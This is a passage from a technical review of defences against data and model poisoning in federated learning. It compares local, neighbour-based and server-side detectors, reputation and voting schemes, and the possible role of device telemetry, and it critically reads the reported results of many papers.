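where $E(h(x))$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate it and $c(n)$ is the typical number for a set of $n$ records. A record that takes the typical number of splits scores 0.5, and one that is easier to isolate scores closer to 1.

Each client discards its highest-scoring records and trains on the rest. The cut-off is a percentile, so a client discards roughly the same share of its records whether or not anyone has poisoned them. The server then compares each update with the median update, lowers the reputation of clients whose updates are far from it, and ignores clients whose reputation falls too low.

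Anley and colleagues also tested the reputation scheme without the client filter, which shows what the filter adds. The table gives F1 scores with 40% of clients poisoned. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of real cases found), and a perfect score is 100%.

| Traffic dataset | Plain averaging | Reputation scheme only | Reputation scheme and client filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2018 | 85.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
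| BoT-IoT | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 84.9% | 89.9% | 92.9% |

The filter added 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points here, but only 1.0 to 1.3 points with 10% of clients poisoned. These figures must measure how well the finished model recognised network attacks, not the share of poisoned clients that the filter caught, because plain averaging also has a score and doesn't look for poison.

A separate test varied the share of records that the filter treats as suspect. At 5%, the system detected more than 95% of the poisoning with a false-alarm rate below 3%. At 1%, it detected about 85% with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

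On BoT-IoT, a round took 2.2 minutes with both defences and 1.2 minutes with plain averaging. The defences cut training from 50 rounds to 40, but total training time still rose from 60 minutes to 88, so faster convergence did not offset the longer rounds, contrary to what Anley and colleagues argue. Training with only the reputation scheme took about 81 minutes, so the server's part of the defence accounted for most of the extra time.

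### Changes that a company wants to keep secret

A client may want to detect a change in its data without letting anyone else detect it. *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue* (Brunner and Montuoro, 2024) describes competing manufacturers who jointly train a model to predict faulty components. When one of them starts making a new component, it may produce more defects for a while because it has less experience. A poisoning detector could mistake the resulting change in its data for corruption, and a rival could use the change to work out when the new product is coming.

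Brunner and Montuoro tested how much a rival could learn from the shared model alone. In simulations with two to ten clients, they changed the mix of classes on one client, or on three when there were ten. In the tests with handwritten digits, the split between even and odd went from roughly equal to 70:30. The rival subtracted its own contribution from the shared model and measured how the remainder changed from round to round. This measurement jumped suddenly when the mix shifted, even though the model's loss on the rival's test data looked normal.

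A manufacturer that notices a severe shift in its own validation results can withhold the update. The popular poisoning detectors that Brunner and Montuoro reviewed all run at the server, where an alarm would alert the operator to the change that the manufacturer wanted to hide. This is a good reason to run the detector locally. However, keeping telemetry on the device prevents only one kind of leak. The parameters can still reveal the shift if the manufacturer sends its update, and the other members of a small group may notice if it doesn't.

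### An owner who ignores the alarm

The main objection to local analysis is that its alarm goes to the device's owner. An honest shopkeeper will respond by cleaning the camera lens, but one who mislabelled the pictures on purpose can ignore the alarm, switch off the detector or raise the threshold until it never sounds. Keeping everything on the device protects the owner's privacy, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the result, so the server cannot tell a clean round from a disabled detector.

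FLIFRA has this weakness because it relies on every client to run the filter before training, yet Anley and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls some of the devices and can upload any update. Such an attacker could skip the filter, leaving only the reputation scheme at the server. The filter's extra 2.6 to 3.5 points therefore seem to depend on the attacker running it. An ordinary local program cannot solve this, though a monitor that the device's owner cannot alter might.

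The objection is much weaker when the owner is honest. Kuchida's motivating example is a drone whose lens has been smeared or blocked, by accident or by someone else's tampering. The drone's operator wants working cameras and has no reason to suppress the warning. A local alarm for such faults reaches the person best placed to fix them.

### Checking the server

Clients may also need protection from a dishonest server. A server can alter the model it sends out so that a client's next update reveals some of the client's training images. The client then has a strong incentive to run a detector and act on its results.

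*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) proposes a short test before each round. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples and tracks the parameters of a few layers that attackers commonly alter and the outputs of some other layers. For each statistic, it calculates how many standard deviations the current value is from the average so far. If any result exceeds a threshold, the client skips the round.

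The test took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so a Raspberry Pi would probably need much longer. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because the largest deviations reached thousands of standard deviations even without an attack, probably because the first few training steps are nearly identical and their spread is tiny. Under one attack the figure was close to 100 billion, so it was still easy to distinguish from normal training.

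In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) have the client keep its own model from the last round it joined. When a new model arrives, the client runs both on its own data and stops training if the losses or gradients differ suspiciously. They report that these checks were effective in simulations with 10 and 100 clients. They also tested rounds with only 30% of the clients, because a client that has missed rounds compares the new model with an old one and may mistake normal training progress for tampering. A telemetry baseline could become outdated in the same way on a device that rarely trains.

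El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2026), in *Poison to Detect*, studied a subtler attack. The server pretends to average everyone's updates but sends the targeted client a model built only from that client's updates. Over several rounds, the model memorises the client's data. In a test with handwritten digits, an attacker given one picture from the training set and one from outside it could identify the training picture about 70% of the time, up from 51% with an honest server.

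To detect this, the client plants a signal that honest averaging should dilute. In one test it deliberately mislabels some examples from its rarest class, trains on them, and calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{local}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{returned}}$$

where both accuracies measure how often a model reproduces the wrong labels. Suppose the client's own model reproduces 90% of them. If the returned model reproduces 10%, the score is 0.8, and the other clients' data have corrected the error. If it reproduces 85%, the score is 0.05, and the server has probably returned little more than the client's own model. A second test plants a visual trigger, such as a white patch in the corner of some pictures. A third adds a small secret pattern, or fingerprint, to the update and measures how much of it comes back.

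The paper's abstract reports detection within one or two rounds and F1 scores of up to 0.7 when the server targets one client. The detailed results are often better. With one target among five clients, the fingerprint scored 1.0 on four datasets and 0.8 on the fifth. The mislabelling test scored between 0.68 and 1.0, and the trigger between 0.67 and 0.91. The lowest of these scores are poor, because a client that always raised the alarm would score 0.67 if attacked and honest cases were equally common, as the accuracy and precision figures imply. On one dataset, the mislabelling test caught every attack, but almost half of its alarms were false.

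Detection was harder when the server targeted three of seven clients at once, because their signals diluted one another. In this case, the fingerprint failed on four of the five datasets. Mislabelling still revealed the attack in the first round on four datasets and in the tenth round on the fifth.

The tests can reduce the shared model's accuracy, which fell by about 2% when ten of twenty clients mislabelled 35% of their rarest class. A client with very unusual data may also raise a false alarm, because no other client's data counteract the signal it planted. A server that screens updates for poisoning may exclude an honest client for running the test, and a telemetry detector that worked on label flipping could also mistake the test for an attack.

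Telemetry would probably help little in checking the server. Like wrong labels, altered parameter values should barely change a client's processor load. An added layer would increase that load, but Wang and Li note that standard software already rejects or ignores parameters for layers the client's model lacks.

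## The case for sharing telemetry with neighbouring clients

A local alarm does not protect anyone if the device's owner ignores it. If camera 7 also sends a summary of its telemetry to the cameras around it, they can make the comparison themselves and give its parameters less weight, whatever its owner wants. Where there is no server, these neighbours are the only other machines that can do this. Each camera receives summaries only from its own neighbours, so nobody collects telemetry from the whole street.

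Neighbours are also a natural comparison group. The cameras on the street are the same model, run the same training program and are exposed to the same weather. If a heatwave warms every processor by ten degrees, camera 7's readings look abnormal against its own history but normal beside those from cameras 6 and 8. The same is true if a software update adds a background process to every camera. Comparing neighbours filters out the effects of shared causes and leaves differences specific to one device, which could come from poisoned data or a clogged fan. Kuchida suggests that correlating behaviour across devices could reduce false alarms, and mentions "collaborative validation across multiple devices" as a possible extension, but does not specify or test a method.

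Telemetry might also help neighbours find where poison enters the network. Suppose camera 7 trains on poisoned pictures and camera 6 on clean ones. After one exchange, camera 6 has averaged some of camera 7's errors into its own parameters, so camera 5 may find camera 6's parameters suspicious. But camera 6's processor has worked only on clean pictures, so its telemetry should look normal. Kuchida's federated experiments offer some support. The clean boards used as the zero-poison reference started training from a shared model that poisoned boards had helped to build, and the DCPI measured against those clean boards still rose with the level of poisoning.

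### A protocol for one round

The protocol below is a proposal. Its parameter check resembles checks that researchers have tried, while its telemetry check is based on Kuchida's results and on inference.

Suppose camera 6 exchanges messages with cameras 4, 5, 7 and 8. When local training ends, each camera reduces its log to a few numbers, such as the training time per picture, the average processor load, the rise in temperature since training began and the change-point rate. Measuring time per picture makes cameras that hold different numbers of pictures comparable. The summary also gives neighbours less information for profiling a shopkeeper than the raw log would.

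Each camera adds its identity and the round number to the summary, signs it with a private key, and sends it along with its parameters. The signature lets a recipient confirm who sent the summary and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the numbers are true.

Camera 6 then compares every summary with the median of the group, its own included. For a reading $x_j$ from camera $j$, the score is

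$$z_j = \frac{|x_j - \mathrm{med}(x)|}{\mathrm{MAD}(x)}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the readings from their own median. If the five cameras take 98, 100, 101, 102 and 130 milliseconds per picture, the median is 101 and the MAD is 1. The slowest camera scores 29, and the next highest score is 3. The MAD needs a minimum value, because five nearly identical cameras would otherwise give a trivial difference an enormous score.

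A mean and standard deviation would work badly here. The slow camera raises the mean to 106.2 and the standard deviation to 13.4, so it is only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. In a group of five, no reading can be further away, however extreme. In a group of ten the limit is about 2.8, so the common rule of flagging anything beyond three standard deviations would never flag any of the street's ten cameras.

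Next, camera 6 checks the parameters, for example by testing whether each neighbour's latest changes point in roughly the same direction as the group's median change. It then gives each camera $j$ a weight $a_j$ of 1 if both checks pass, ½ if one fails and 0 if both fail, and computes

$$w_6^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

where the sum includes camera 6 itself. If camera 7 fails only the telemetry check and the others pass everything, its share of the average falls from 20% to 11%.

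The telemetry and parameter checks should make errors for different reasons. For example, heat from a wall can distort a camera's telemetry without changing its parameters. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of clean cameras and the errors were independent, both checks would flag only 0.25% of them. In practice the errors would overlap somewhat, since an unusual set of pictures could affect both the workload and the parameters. The half weight is a compromise because only one check may catch some attacks, such as when a client rewrites its parameters or skips training.

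### What neighbours already measure

The nearest relative of this protocol is a reputation system that Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *RepuNet*, built for decentralised federated learning. Each client scores its neighbours on four measures. Two concern the model: its similarity to the client's own and the fraction of parameters that changed. The others are how late the neighbour's model arrives and how many messages it sends. The client combines the four into one number, blends it with the neighbour's earlier scores, and then, if other clients have sent their opinions, adjusts the result:

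$$R \leftarrow \eta R + (1-\eta)\,\bar{F}$$

Here $R$ is the neighbour's reputation, $\bar{F}$ is the average reputation that other clients report for it, and $\eta$ sets how much the client relies on its own assessment. The client discards models from neighbours whose reputation is below a threshold and weights the rest by reputation. A neighbour that behaves better in later rounds can regain its influence.

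Arrival time is a crude form of telemetry, but it has the great advantage that the receiver measures it. If poisoned data slowed camera 7's training by 20%, its parameters would reach camera 6 late, and camera 7's owner could not change the arrival time that camera 6 recorded. However, a weak wireless signal would also delay them. RepuNet also checked for late messages, but its attackers altered models, delayed messages on purpose or flooded the network, so the delay was part of the attack rather than a symptom of bad data.

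Marroqui Penalva and colleagues tested up to 25 clients with unevenly distributed data and attacks of several intensities. They report F1 scores above 95% on handwritten digits and about 76% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They present these scores as evidence of detection, but one would also expect such a gap between easy and hard pictures if the scores measured how well the finished model classified the pictures.

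Comparing models for similarity has an obvious weakness, because an honest client with unusual data produces an unusual model. In a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, Chen (2024), in *Design and Implementation of an Information Metrics-based Anomaly Model Detector*, tried to avoid this with a method called AIDFL, which looks for disorder within a model's outputs. It multiplies a client's data by the model's weights to get a set of features $F$, and sorts these into five clusters, with assignments $A$. It then estimates two quantities:

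$$I(F;A) = H(F) + H(A) - H(F,A)$$

$$H(F \mid A) = H(F) - I(F;A)$$

The entropy $H$ measures disorder. The mutual information $I(F;A)$ is how much knowing the clusters reduces the disorder in the features, and the conditional entropy $H(F \mid A)$ is the disorder that remains. AIDFL treats values more than three standard deviations from the mean as anomalies.

Chen describes this as a way to filter out malicious updates from other clients, but the pseudocode applies the cut-off to the individual samples in each client's own dataset. It scales the client's parameters by the weights of the samples that pass, then pools the results across clients. The method would therefore work only if a dishonest client screened its own data honestly. Local filtering has the same weakness, which involving neighbours was supposed to remove.

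In the thesis, Chen tested AIDFL on ten clients, with 10, 30, 50 or 70% of them poisoned. When every label on the poisoned clients was flipped, accuracy on handwritten digits stayed between 93.6 and 93.9%, much the same as without an attack. On pictures of clothing, accuracy fell from 84.0 to 59.1% when seven of the ten clients trained on images covered in white specks. The flipped-label result is hard to interpret because Chen never ran the attack without a defence. The versions compared with AIDFL averaged the parameters differently but kept the same detector. In the clean runs, clients came close to their final accuracy after one round, which suggests that honest clients may have learned most of what they needed from their own data.

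### Voting on a shared verdict

When each client judges its neighbours separately, camera 6 may reject camera 7's parameters while camera 8 accepts them and passes on the damage. A vote can produce one decision for all clients. In *FIDELIS*, every client trains a detector, or judge, on public data, and the clients then vote twice.

The first vote chooses one judge for the whole network. The clients publish their judges on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite. Each client tests every judge on a clean part of the public dataset and votes to approve those that raise no alarm. The clients encrypt their votes so that they can be added up without decrypting any single vote, which prevents a dishonest client from basing its vote on the running total. The judge with the most votes stays in place throughout training.

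In the second vote, every client runs every model update on the public test pictures, summarises the resulting gradients and passes the summary to the judge. An update enters the average only if more than half of the clients accept it.

The first vote has a serious gap. It tests the judges only on clean data, so a judge that never raises an alarm gets full marks. A dishonest client could submit such a judge, and honest clients following the rules would vote for it. Also testing the judges on some deliberately poisoned examples would close the gap.

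The experiments used 50, 100 and 150 clients classifying cats and dogs. A quarter of the clients were malicious and had flipped labels on 35% of their pictures. The judge usually caught 95 to 100% of the malicious updates, but its F1 score was only 70 to 75%. At those rates, about four in ten alarms were false, and the judge flagged roughly one honest update in four. The shared model's accuracy still stayed above 98% with up to 35% of clients malicious, probably because cats and dogs are easy for a pretrained model and the remaining honest clients had plenty of pictures.

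Voting on telemetry in this way would be harder because other clients can't repeat what camera 7 did that afternoon to check its telemetry, whereas any client can run camera 7's model on public pictures to check what another voter found.

Clients can also pool their ratings of one another without voting on each update. In *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024) had clients record these ratings in a shared ledger, where a program combined them into one reputation per client. Camera 2 could then learn, without receiving camera 7's model, that cameras 6 and 8 rated camera 7 poorly. This helps in large networks, where it is impractical for every client to inspect every other.

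### False accusations and collusion

Any system that uses neighbours' reports can be attacked with false ones. In a bad-mouthing attack, malicious clients rate honest participants poorly or rate one another's bad models highly. Suppose camera 5 rates camera 7 at 0.9 and uses RepuNet's formula with $\eta = 0.7$. If the other cameras falsely report an average of 0.2, camera 7's reputation drops to 0.69, and its pictures of glass count for less in the model. Von der Assen and colleagues tested both bad-mouthing and model poisoning and report that their system withstood them, on the assumption that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

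A stronger answer is to make every accuser publish the evidence. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, designed such a scheme for hospitals that train a model together. A round has the following steps:

1. Each client publishes a hash of its update, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the update. It also publishes the size of the change in each of the model's four weight matrices.
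2. Once every client has done so, it sends the full update to between four and six validators. The previous block of the ledger determines who they are, so no client can choose its own inspectors.
3. Each validator compares the four sizes with the medians of the other updates it holds. A size is abnormal if it is more than 2.5 times the median or less than a tenth of it, and two abnormal sizes lead to rejection. The validator also rejects an update that points clearly against the median direction.
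4. The validator signs and publishes its vote with the numbers behind it. Votes count in proportion to the validators' reputations.

Anyone can recompute the size test from the published figures. The direction test needs the updates themselves, so a rejected client may challenge the validator to disclose them. The system permanently expels a validator whose vote contradicts its own evidence. An abnormal update only lowers a client's reputation and may lead to a temporary suspension, since an honest hospital with unusual patients can also produce one.

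Abed and colleagues simulated 20 clients classifying images of colon tissue. When three, six or nine of them voted against every update they inspected, the system expelled all the false accusers and no honest clients. It was much less consistent at recognising bad models. The table gives the results with four attackers and unevenly distributed data.

| Attack on the parameters | Malicious updates excluded | Honest updates excluded |
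|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise | 93.0% | 0.3% |
| Reversing every sign | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| Fang (tuned against an assumed averaging rule) | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Min-Max (as far from honest updates as they are from each other) | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| LIE (a small shift within the honest range) | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The last three attacks model their malicious updates on the honest ones. In the LIE attack, the malicious updates were closer to the median direction than the honest ones were, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 against 0.23, where 1 means the same direction. The experiment gave these attackers every honest update in the round, which they would not see under the real protocol. With only four attackers, the attacks also did little damage, leaving the shared model's accuracy above 76%, compared with 77.6% without an attack.

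The danger grows with the number of colluders. Accuracy was still 77.6% when eight of the 20 clients reversed the signs of their updates, but it fell to 13.2% with ten, because the attackers' updates had become the median and the validators rejected 96% of honest updates. Even 11 attackers sending random noise did not have this effect, because their errors pointed in different directions.

A telemetry check based on medians has the same limit, and a street can reach it without any collusion. If a dust storm coats most of the lenses, the median reading comes from a dirty camera and the few clean ones become the outliers. Collusion is easier where the network's layout fixes who inspects whom. The owner of two adjacent shops could supply both of a camera's neighbours, so a small share of dishonest owners overall does not guarantee an honest majority nearby. Assigning inspectors at random, as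 in PoCQ, makes collusion harder, but an inspector at the far end of the street may not share the camera's sun and shade.

PoCQ's publishing rules would transfer well to telemetry. If every camera had to publish a hash of its summary before any camera revealed one, a dishonest owner could not wait for the neighbours' readings and then report the median. Anyone could also recompute an accusation from the published summaries, but false readings would produce the same false verdict. A PoCQ validator can check the published sizes against the update it holds, but camera 6 has nothing to check camera 7's reported processor load against.

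Abed and colleagues criticise LBFL, an earlier system, for much the same reason. It credits clients partly for the dataset size and number of training passes they report, and other clients cannot readily verify either figure.

### Newcomers and unlike devices

A newly installed camera has had no time to build a reputation. *PoCQ* gives each new client a reputation of 0.5. After a five-round warm-up, each round changes the client's reputation $R$ to $0.9R + 0.1$ if the other clients accept its update and $0.9R - 0.1$ if they reject it. Three rejections in a row take a new client from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.215 and then 0.094, which is below the suspension threshold of 0.1. The first suspension lasts five rounds, and each further one lasts twice as long.

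With these numbers, a client whose update fails every fourth round has an average reputation of about 0.5 in the long run and never reaches the threshold. This leniency is reasonable for a camera that the morning sun sometimes disrupts, but it also lets an attacker poison one round in four.

A neutral starting score also gives a client with a bad reputation a reason to rejoin under a new name. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) removes this incentive by starting newcomers at zero. In its simulations, newcomers and reformed attackers could still earn high reputations, but only slowly. Reputations also fell slowly, and a client that turned malicious at training epoch 100 did not drop to the level of the other bad clients until around epoch 260. A street of cameras that finishes training in 40 rounds would hardly benefit from scores that change at this rate.

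One owner may also create many fake clients to outvote the real ones. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) weights votes by reputation, so many new identities together have little influence. Its evaluation used 1,000 nodes across three cloud providers. But the method depends on a public benchmark for testing the models, and telemetry has no equivalent. Fake identities are easier to spot when the clients are wall-mounted cameras, because a supplier can issue one signing key to each physical device.

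Whatever its starting value, a client's reputation is only as accurate as the verdicts used to update it. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) simulated reputations using the detection and false-alarm rates of several defences. With a strong defence, the average reputations of honest and malicious clients ended about 0.68 apart. With a weaker one, on unevenly distributed data, some malicious clients had reputations as high as 0.85. Averaging over many rounds smooths out random errors in telemetry, but it cannot correct consistent ones, such as those from a camera that looks abnormal every afternoon because it faces west.

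Differences between honest clients can cause many false accusations. In Abed and colleagues' tests with uneven data and no malicious clients, PoCQ excluded 0.5% of honest updates. VBFL, whose validators retrain each model and test it on their own private data, excluded 10.4%, and LBFL excluded 80.8%. A validator with one mix of pictures is a poor judge of a model trained on another. PoCQ did better partly because it tolerates one abnormal weight matrix out of four. A telemetry check could similarly require at least two unusual readings, preferably with different causes. Load and temperature usually rise together, so they should not count as two.

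Neighbours would also need to adjust for hardware differences, because a plain comparison of temperatures would flag a device like Gu and colleagues' fanless computer in every round. Each device could instead report how far its readings are from its own clean baseline, divided by their usual spread, and the neighbours could compare these figures. A fanless camera that is five degrees warmer than usual would then look normal if the others were also warmer than usual by a similar multiple of their own spread. However, the neighbours would have to trust one more number from the device, and a baseline that was not clean would mislead them too.

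When devices are very different, comparing only those of the same model with similar work is better, even if they are not next to each other, but it makes the groups smaller. In a group of three cameras, the median tolerates one bad reading, but in a group of two it doesn't show which reading is bad. On a street with one phone, one drone and one camera, no device has a comparison group, so each can only be compared with its own history.

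## The case for sending telemetry to the server

Comparing telemetry is useful only among similar devices, and a company that runs ten thousand cameras can find a hundred of the same model doing similar work in similar weather. In federated learning, every client already reports to the server in each round it joins, so this comparison needs no new network. The operator can also keep the records, so when a camera returns after a month away, its old readings are still available, along with those of every camera that trained in the meantime.

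The server can also compare telemetry with the clients' parameters, unless secure aggregation hides them, and with tests of the shared model after every round. If camera 7's training time jumps by 20%, the operator can check whether its parameters have become unusual and whether the shared model has got worse at recognising glass.

The server also has more computing power. Training alone used about 70% of a Raspberry Pi's capacity in Kuchida's tests, so a demanding detector on the board would slow the training it was monitoring. An operator can run a larger detector on the server and replace it without updating ten thousand cameras.

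Most importantly, the server can leave a client out of the average before any damage spreads. This works even if a shopkeeper ignores alarms, and because the server makes the decision, cameras 6 and 8 can't produce conflicting results about camera 7.

### How telemetry travels with the parameters

Sending telemetry takes little new software. In Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, a client's reply contains one record for the parameters and another for metrics such as loss. Flower's tutorial *Communicate custom Messages* explains how to add the client's running time as a metric. A client could add its processor load or DCPI in the same way. The code for the metrics record, *Code source de flwr.common.record.metricrecord* (2025), accepts only numbers and lists of numbers, and counts eight bytes for each number. The 120 readings from a five-minute round would take 960 bytes,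 plus their names.

Flower automatically averages metrics across clients, which can hide an unusual device. If nine cameras train for 60 seconds and one trains for 90, the average is only 63. To spot the slow camera, the operator needs a program that reads each reply before Flower averages them. FLIP, a platform that uses Flower, forwards each client's metrics separately before combining the replies. Alternatively, a client can put its readings in a configuration record, which Flower doesn't average.

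Reporting device health to a server is also an established practice. Google's Android system, described earlier, collected health reports from a large population of phones, though to find malfunctions rather than poisoning.

### Detectors that need only a few numbers

The tested methods most similar to a server-side telemetry detector use a few numbers per client. One is the 2022 accuracy check by Valadi and colleagues, described earlier, which flagged clients whose models scored too far below the average. The permitted gap shrank as variation among clients fell, from about 13 percentage points at the start to about 5 by the sixteenth round.

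A client's overall accuracy can hide a fault confined to one class. When two clients gave random labels to all their pictures of one class, the check on overall accuracy caught 6 of 32 poisoned contributions. A version that also compared accuracy class by class caught 22, and each version raised three false alarms. Telemetry offers no obvious equivalent, because a processor log doesn't separate activity by class, such as glass, paper or metal.

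Catching the clients did not always improve the model. When the server disconnected two lazy clients in the third round, final accuracy was 1.14 points below the baseline, compared with 1.01 points when they stayed. That difference is smaller than the variation between clean runs. The model learned nothing from the lazy clients' pictures in either case, so excluding them could do little to improve accuracy.

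Testing ten models on 10,000 pictures took three to four minutes. To avoid delaying training, Valadi and colleagues suggest averaging the clients' contributions before testing them, then rejecting the next contribution from any client that is flagged. However, a client's first bad contribution would still be included in the average. A server could check a few telemetry readings almost instantly.

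A client can also report a number that it has already computed. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, had each client send its average training loss, $\ell$, with its parameters. The server calculates the relative change since the previous round:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{|\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}|}{\ell_{\text{old}} + \epsilon}$$

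where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change is above an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a client whose loss is still high but has hardly moved, which may mean that the client isn't really training. A flagged client stays in the average with a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds.

If camera 7's loss rises from 0.8 to 2.0, the formula gives a change of 1.5. The formula ignores direction, so a healthy fall from 2.0 to 0.8 early in training gives a change of 0.6. An upper threshold of 0.5 would flag both.

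Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with five clients, one of which falsified its reported loss. After 20 rounds, the shared model's accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging. Plain averaging doesn't use the reported losses, so the false report alone can't explain the lower accuracy. Either the attacker's parameters were also harmful or the two runs differed in some other way. Bhaskar and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates, and they did not test poisoned data. A client with poisoned data could presumably avoid detection by reporting a smoothly falling loss.

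A server can time its clients without asking them for anything. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, built this into a reputation scheme that combines three scores. Two of them come from the parameters: how closely a client's update matches the direction of its own past updates, and how far it is from the other clients' updates. The remaining score depends on attendance and punctuality:

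$$r = \beta p + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{1+\sigma}$$

Here $p$ is the share of recent rounds in which the client took part, $\sigma$ is the variance of its response times, and $\beta$ is 0.7. A camera that joined every round and always took the same time would score 1, and one that joined half the rounds with a variance of 1 would score 0.5. The score depends on the unit of time. A standard deviation of two seconds gives a variance of 4 and a punctuality term of 0.2, but the same spread in milliseconds gives a variance of four million and a term of almost zero.

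The server adjusts the weights of the three scores as training proceeds and compares each client's weighted total with a moving threshold. It counts clients above the threshold fully, excludes those below half the threshold from the average, and reduces the influence of the rest.

Younesi and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each of 200 rounds. The table gives some of their F1 scores. ALIE is another name for the LIE attack, which PoCQ's validators failed to detect. Statistical mimicry mixes an honest update with an imitation of other clients' updates and a small, persistent drift.

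| Attack | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Label flipping | 0.929 | 0.891 | 0.790 |
| Statistical mimicry | 0.826 | 0.511 | 0.710 |
| ALIE | 0.863 | 0.226 | 0.293 |

These scores probably measure how well the finished model classified pictures. Younesi and colleagues call them detection scores, but they also report them for a run without an attack, which has no malicious clients to detect. If the scores do measure classification, the scheme protected the model well from label flipping but failed against ALIE on the two harder datasets. Under ALIE, the model's loss also rose from 0.46 to 2.16 on house numbers and from 1.49 to 3.85 on the photographs.

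### Signs from outside the training program

To take over someone else's device, an attacker must first reach it, usually through the network. Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack*, therefore looked for the intrusion rather than the poisoning. A moving-target defence keeps changing a system so that an attacker cannot rely on its layout. Here, the server changes which devices take part.

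A recurrent neural network, a type of model designed for sequences, takes each device's last ten traffic records as input. These contain 78 features, such as packet count and connection duration. The network estimates the probability that an attacker is about to take over the device, and if this is 75% or more, the device skips the next round. A second program, trained by trial and error, selects participants from the remaining devices, balancing the model's loss against delay.

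In the simulation, ten devices travelling in vehicles trained a model to recognise denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. The attacker took over two to four of them in each run. On its own, the chosen traffic detector missed 27% of attacks and raised false alarms on 24% of harmless sequences. With three of the ten devices compromised, those rates would mean about two correct alarms and nearly two false ones. Another version was more accurate overall, at 88%, but missed 88% of attacks.

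The full system did better than its detector. It excluded 92 to 96% of malicious models when the attacker sent greatly exaggerated parameters, and 87 to 94% under the LIE attack. This is possibly because the second program is rewarded for lowering the combined loss and delay of the participating devices, so it may learn to leave out devices whether or not they are malicious. Kianpisheh and colleagues do not report how many honest devices the system excluded.

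Under the crude attack, the shared model's accuracy by the last round was 5% without the defence and 88% with it, close to the 92% achieved with no attack. Under LIE, the undefended model was about as accurate as one that had never been attacked, while the defended model reached only 86%. The server caught most of the malicious models, but removing them did not improve accuracy, and excluding honest devices probably reduced it.

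This approach covers only one cause of poisoning. It would miss mud on a lens, which produces no suspicious traffic, and a dishonest owner, who doesn't need to break into the camera. But network equipment could record the traffic without relying on reports from a device that may already be compromised.

Information about a device can also help the server decide which data to test together. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues) uses provenance metadata, which records where each piece of data came from, including the sensor, its firmware version and the time. In the paper's example, a factory releases a harmful chemical next to the regulator's sensors on days with clean air, so that the model doesn't learn to associate the chemical with pollution. The factory can manipulate the readings, but the paper assumes it can't change the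 record of which sensor took them.

The IBM researchers' method groups the data by source. For each group, it trains one model with the group's data and one without, and tests both on trusted examples. If leaving the group out improves the results by more than a set amount, the method removes that group's data. Testing whole groups makes the poison's effect easier to see than testing one example at a time, and requires far fewer models.

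In a simulation with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, the method needed at least 100 trusted examples to do better than no defence. With 380, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained without the poisoned data. The method still helped when seven devices in ten were compromised. Without any trusted examples, it stopped helping once a quarter of the data was poisoned.

Colluding devices could also evade detection by the version without trusted data. In one simulation, device B supplied false examples that made device A's poison look useful. The model's measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78% when the method removed A's data, so A's data appeared legitimate. Baracaldo and colleagues recommend checking the cleared devices again whenever the method identifies a poisoned one.

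They pooled all the data, which federated learning avoids, but a server could adapt the idea by averaging updates with and without a suspect group. Telemetry could help choose the groups. If 20 cameras began to run hot after the same firmware update, the operator could test their contributions together. The operator would then use the test pictures to decide whether to exclude them, so telemetry would only have to identify the right cameras, not prove that their data were bad. This use of telemetry is plausible but untested.

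### What telemetry adds to a readable update

Bad data can harm the shared model only through the parameters a client sends. A server that can read those parameters already has the direct cause of any damage, while telemetry is at best an indirect sign of it. Telemetry is therefore worth sending only if it reveals something that a detector reading the parameters would miss, or does the same job with fewer resources.

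Such a detector can require little computation. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour, 2026) reduces each update to a short statistical fingerprint, which includes the update's overall size, its largest single change, the relative size of the change in each layer, the skewness of the values and the share of values that are almost zero. The server takes the median fingerprint, excludes clients whose fingerprints are unusually far from it, and averages the remaining updates as usual. The computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas it grows much faster for methods that compare every pair of updates.

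With 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, the shared model averaged 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits across four kinds of attack. Trimmed mean, an older defence that discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, reached 95.9%. But on three tests with transformers, a more complex type of model, trimmed mean was ahead by 0.5 to 2.6 points in the reported averages.

The fingerprint can miss an attack that reverses the sign of every change without altering its size. The update then points in exactly the wrong direction, but only its mean and skewness are different. Mahdavi and colleagues report a detection precision of about 0.80 for this attack, but the figure is suspiciously stable. It hardly moved when they quadrupled the threshold, tripled the number of clients or made the data much more uneven. A detector that flagged nobody would be right about 80% of these clients,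 so the figure may be overall accuracy rather than precision.

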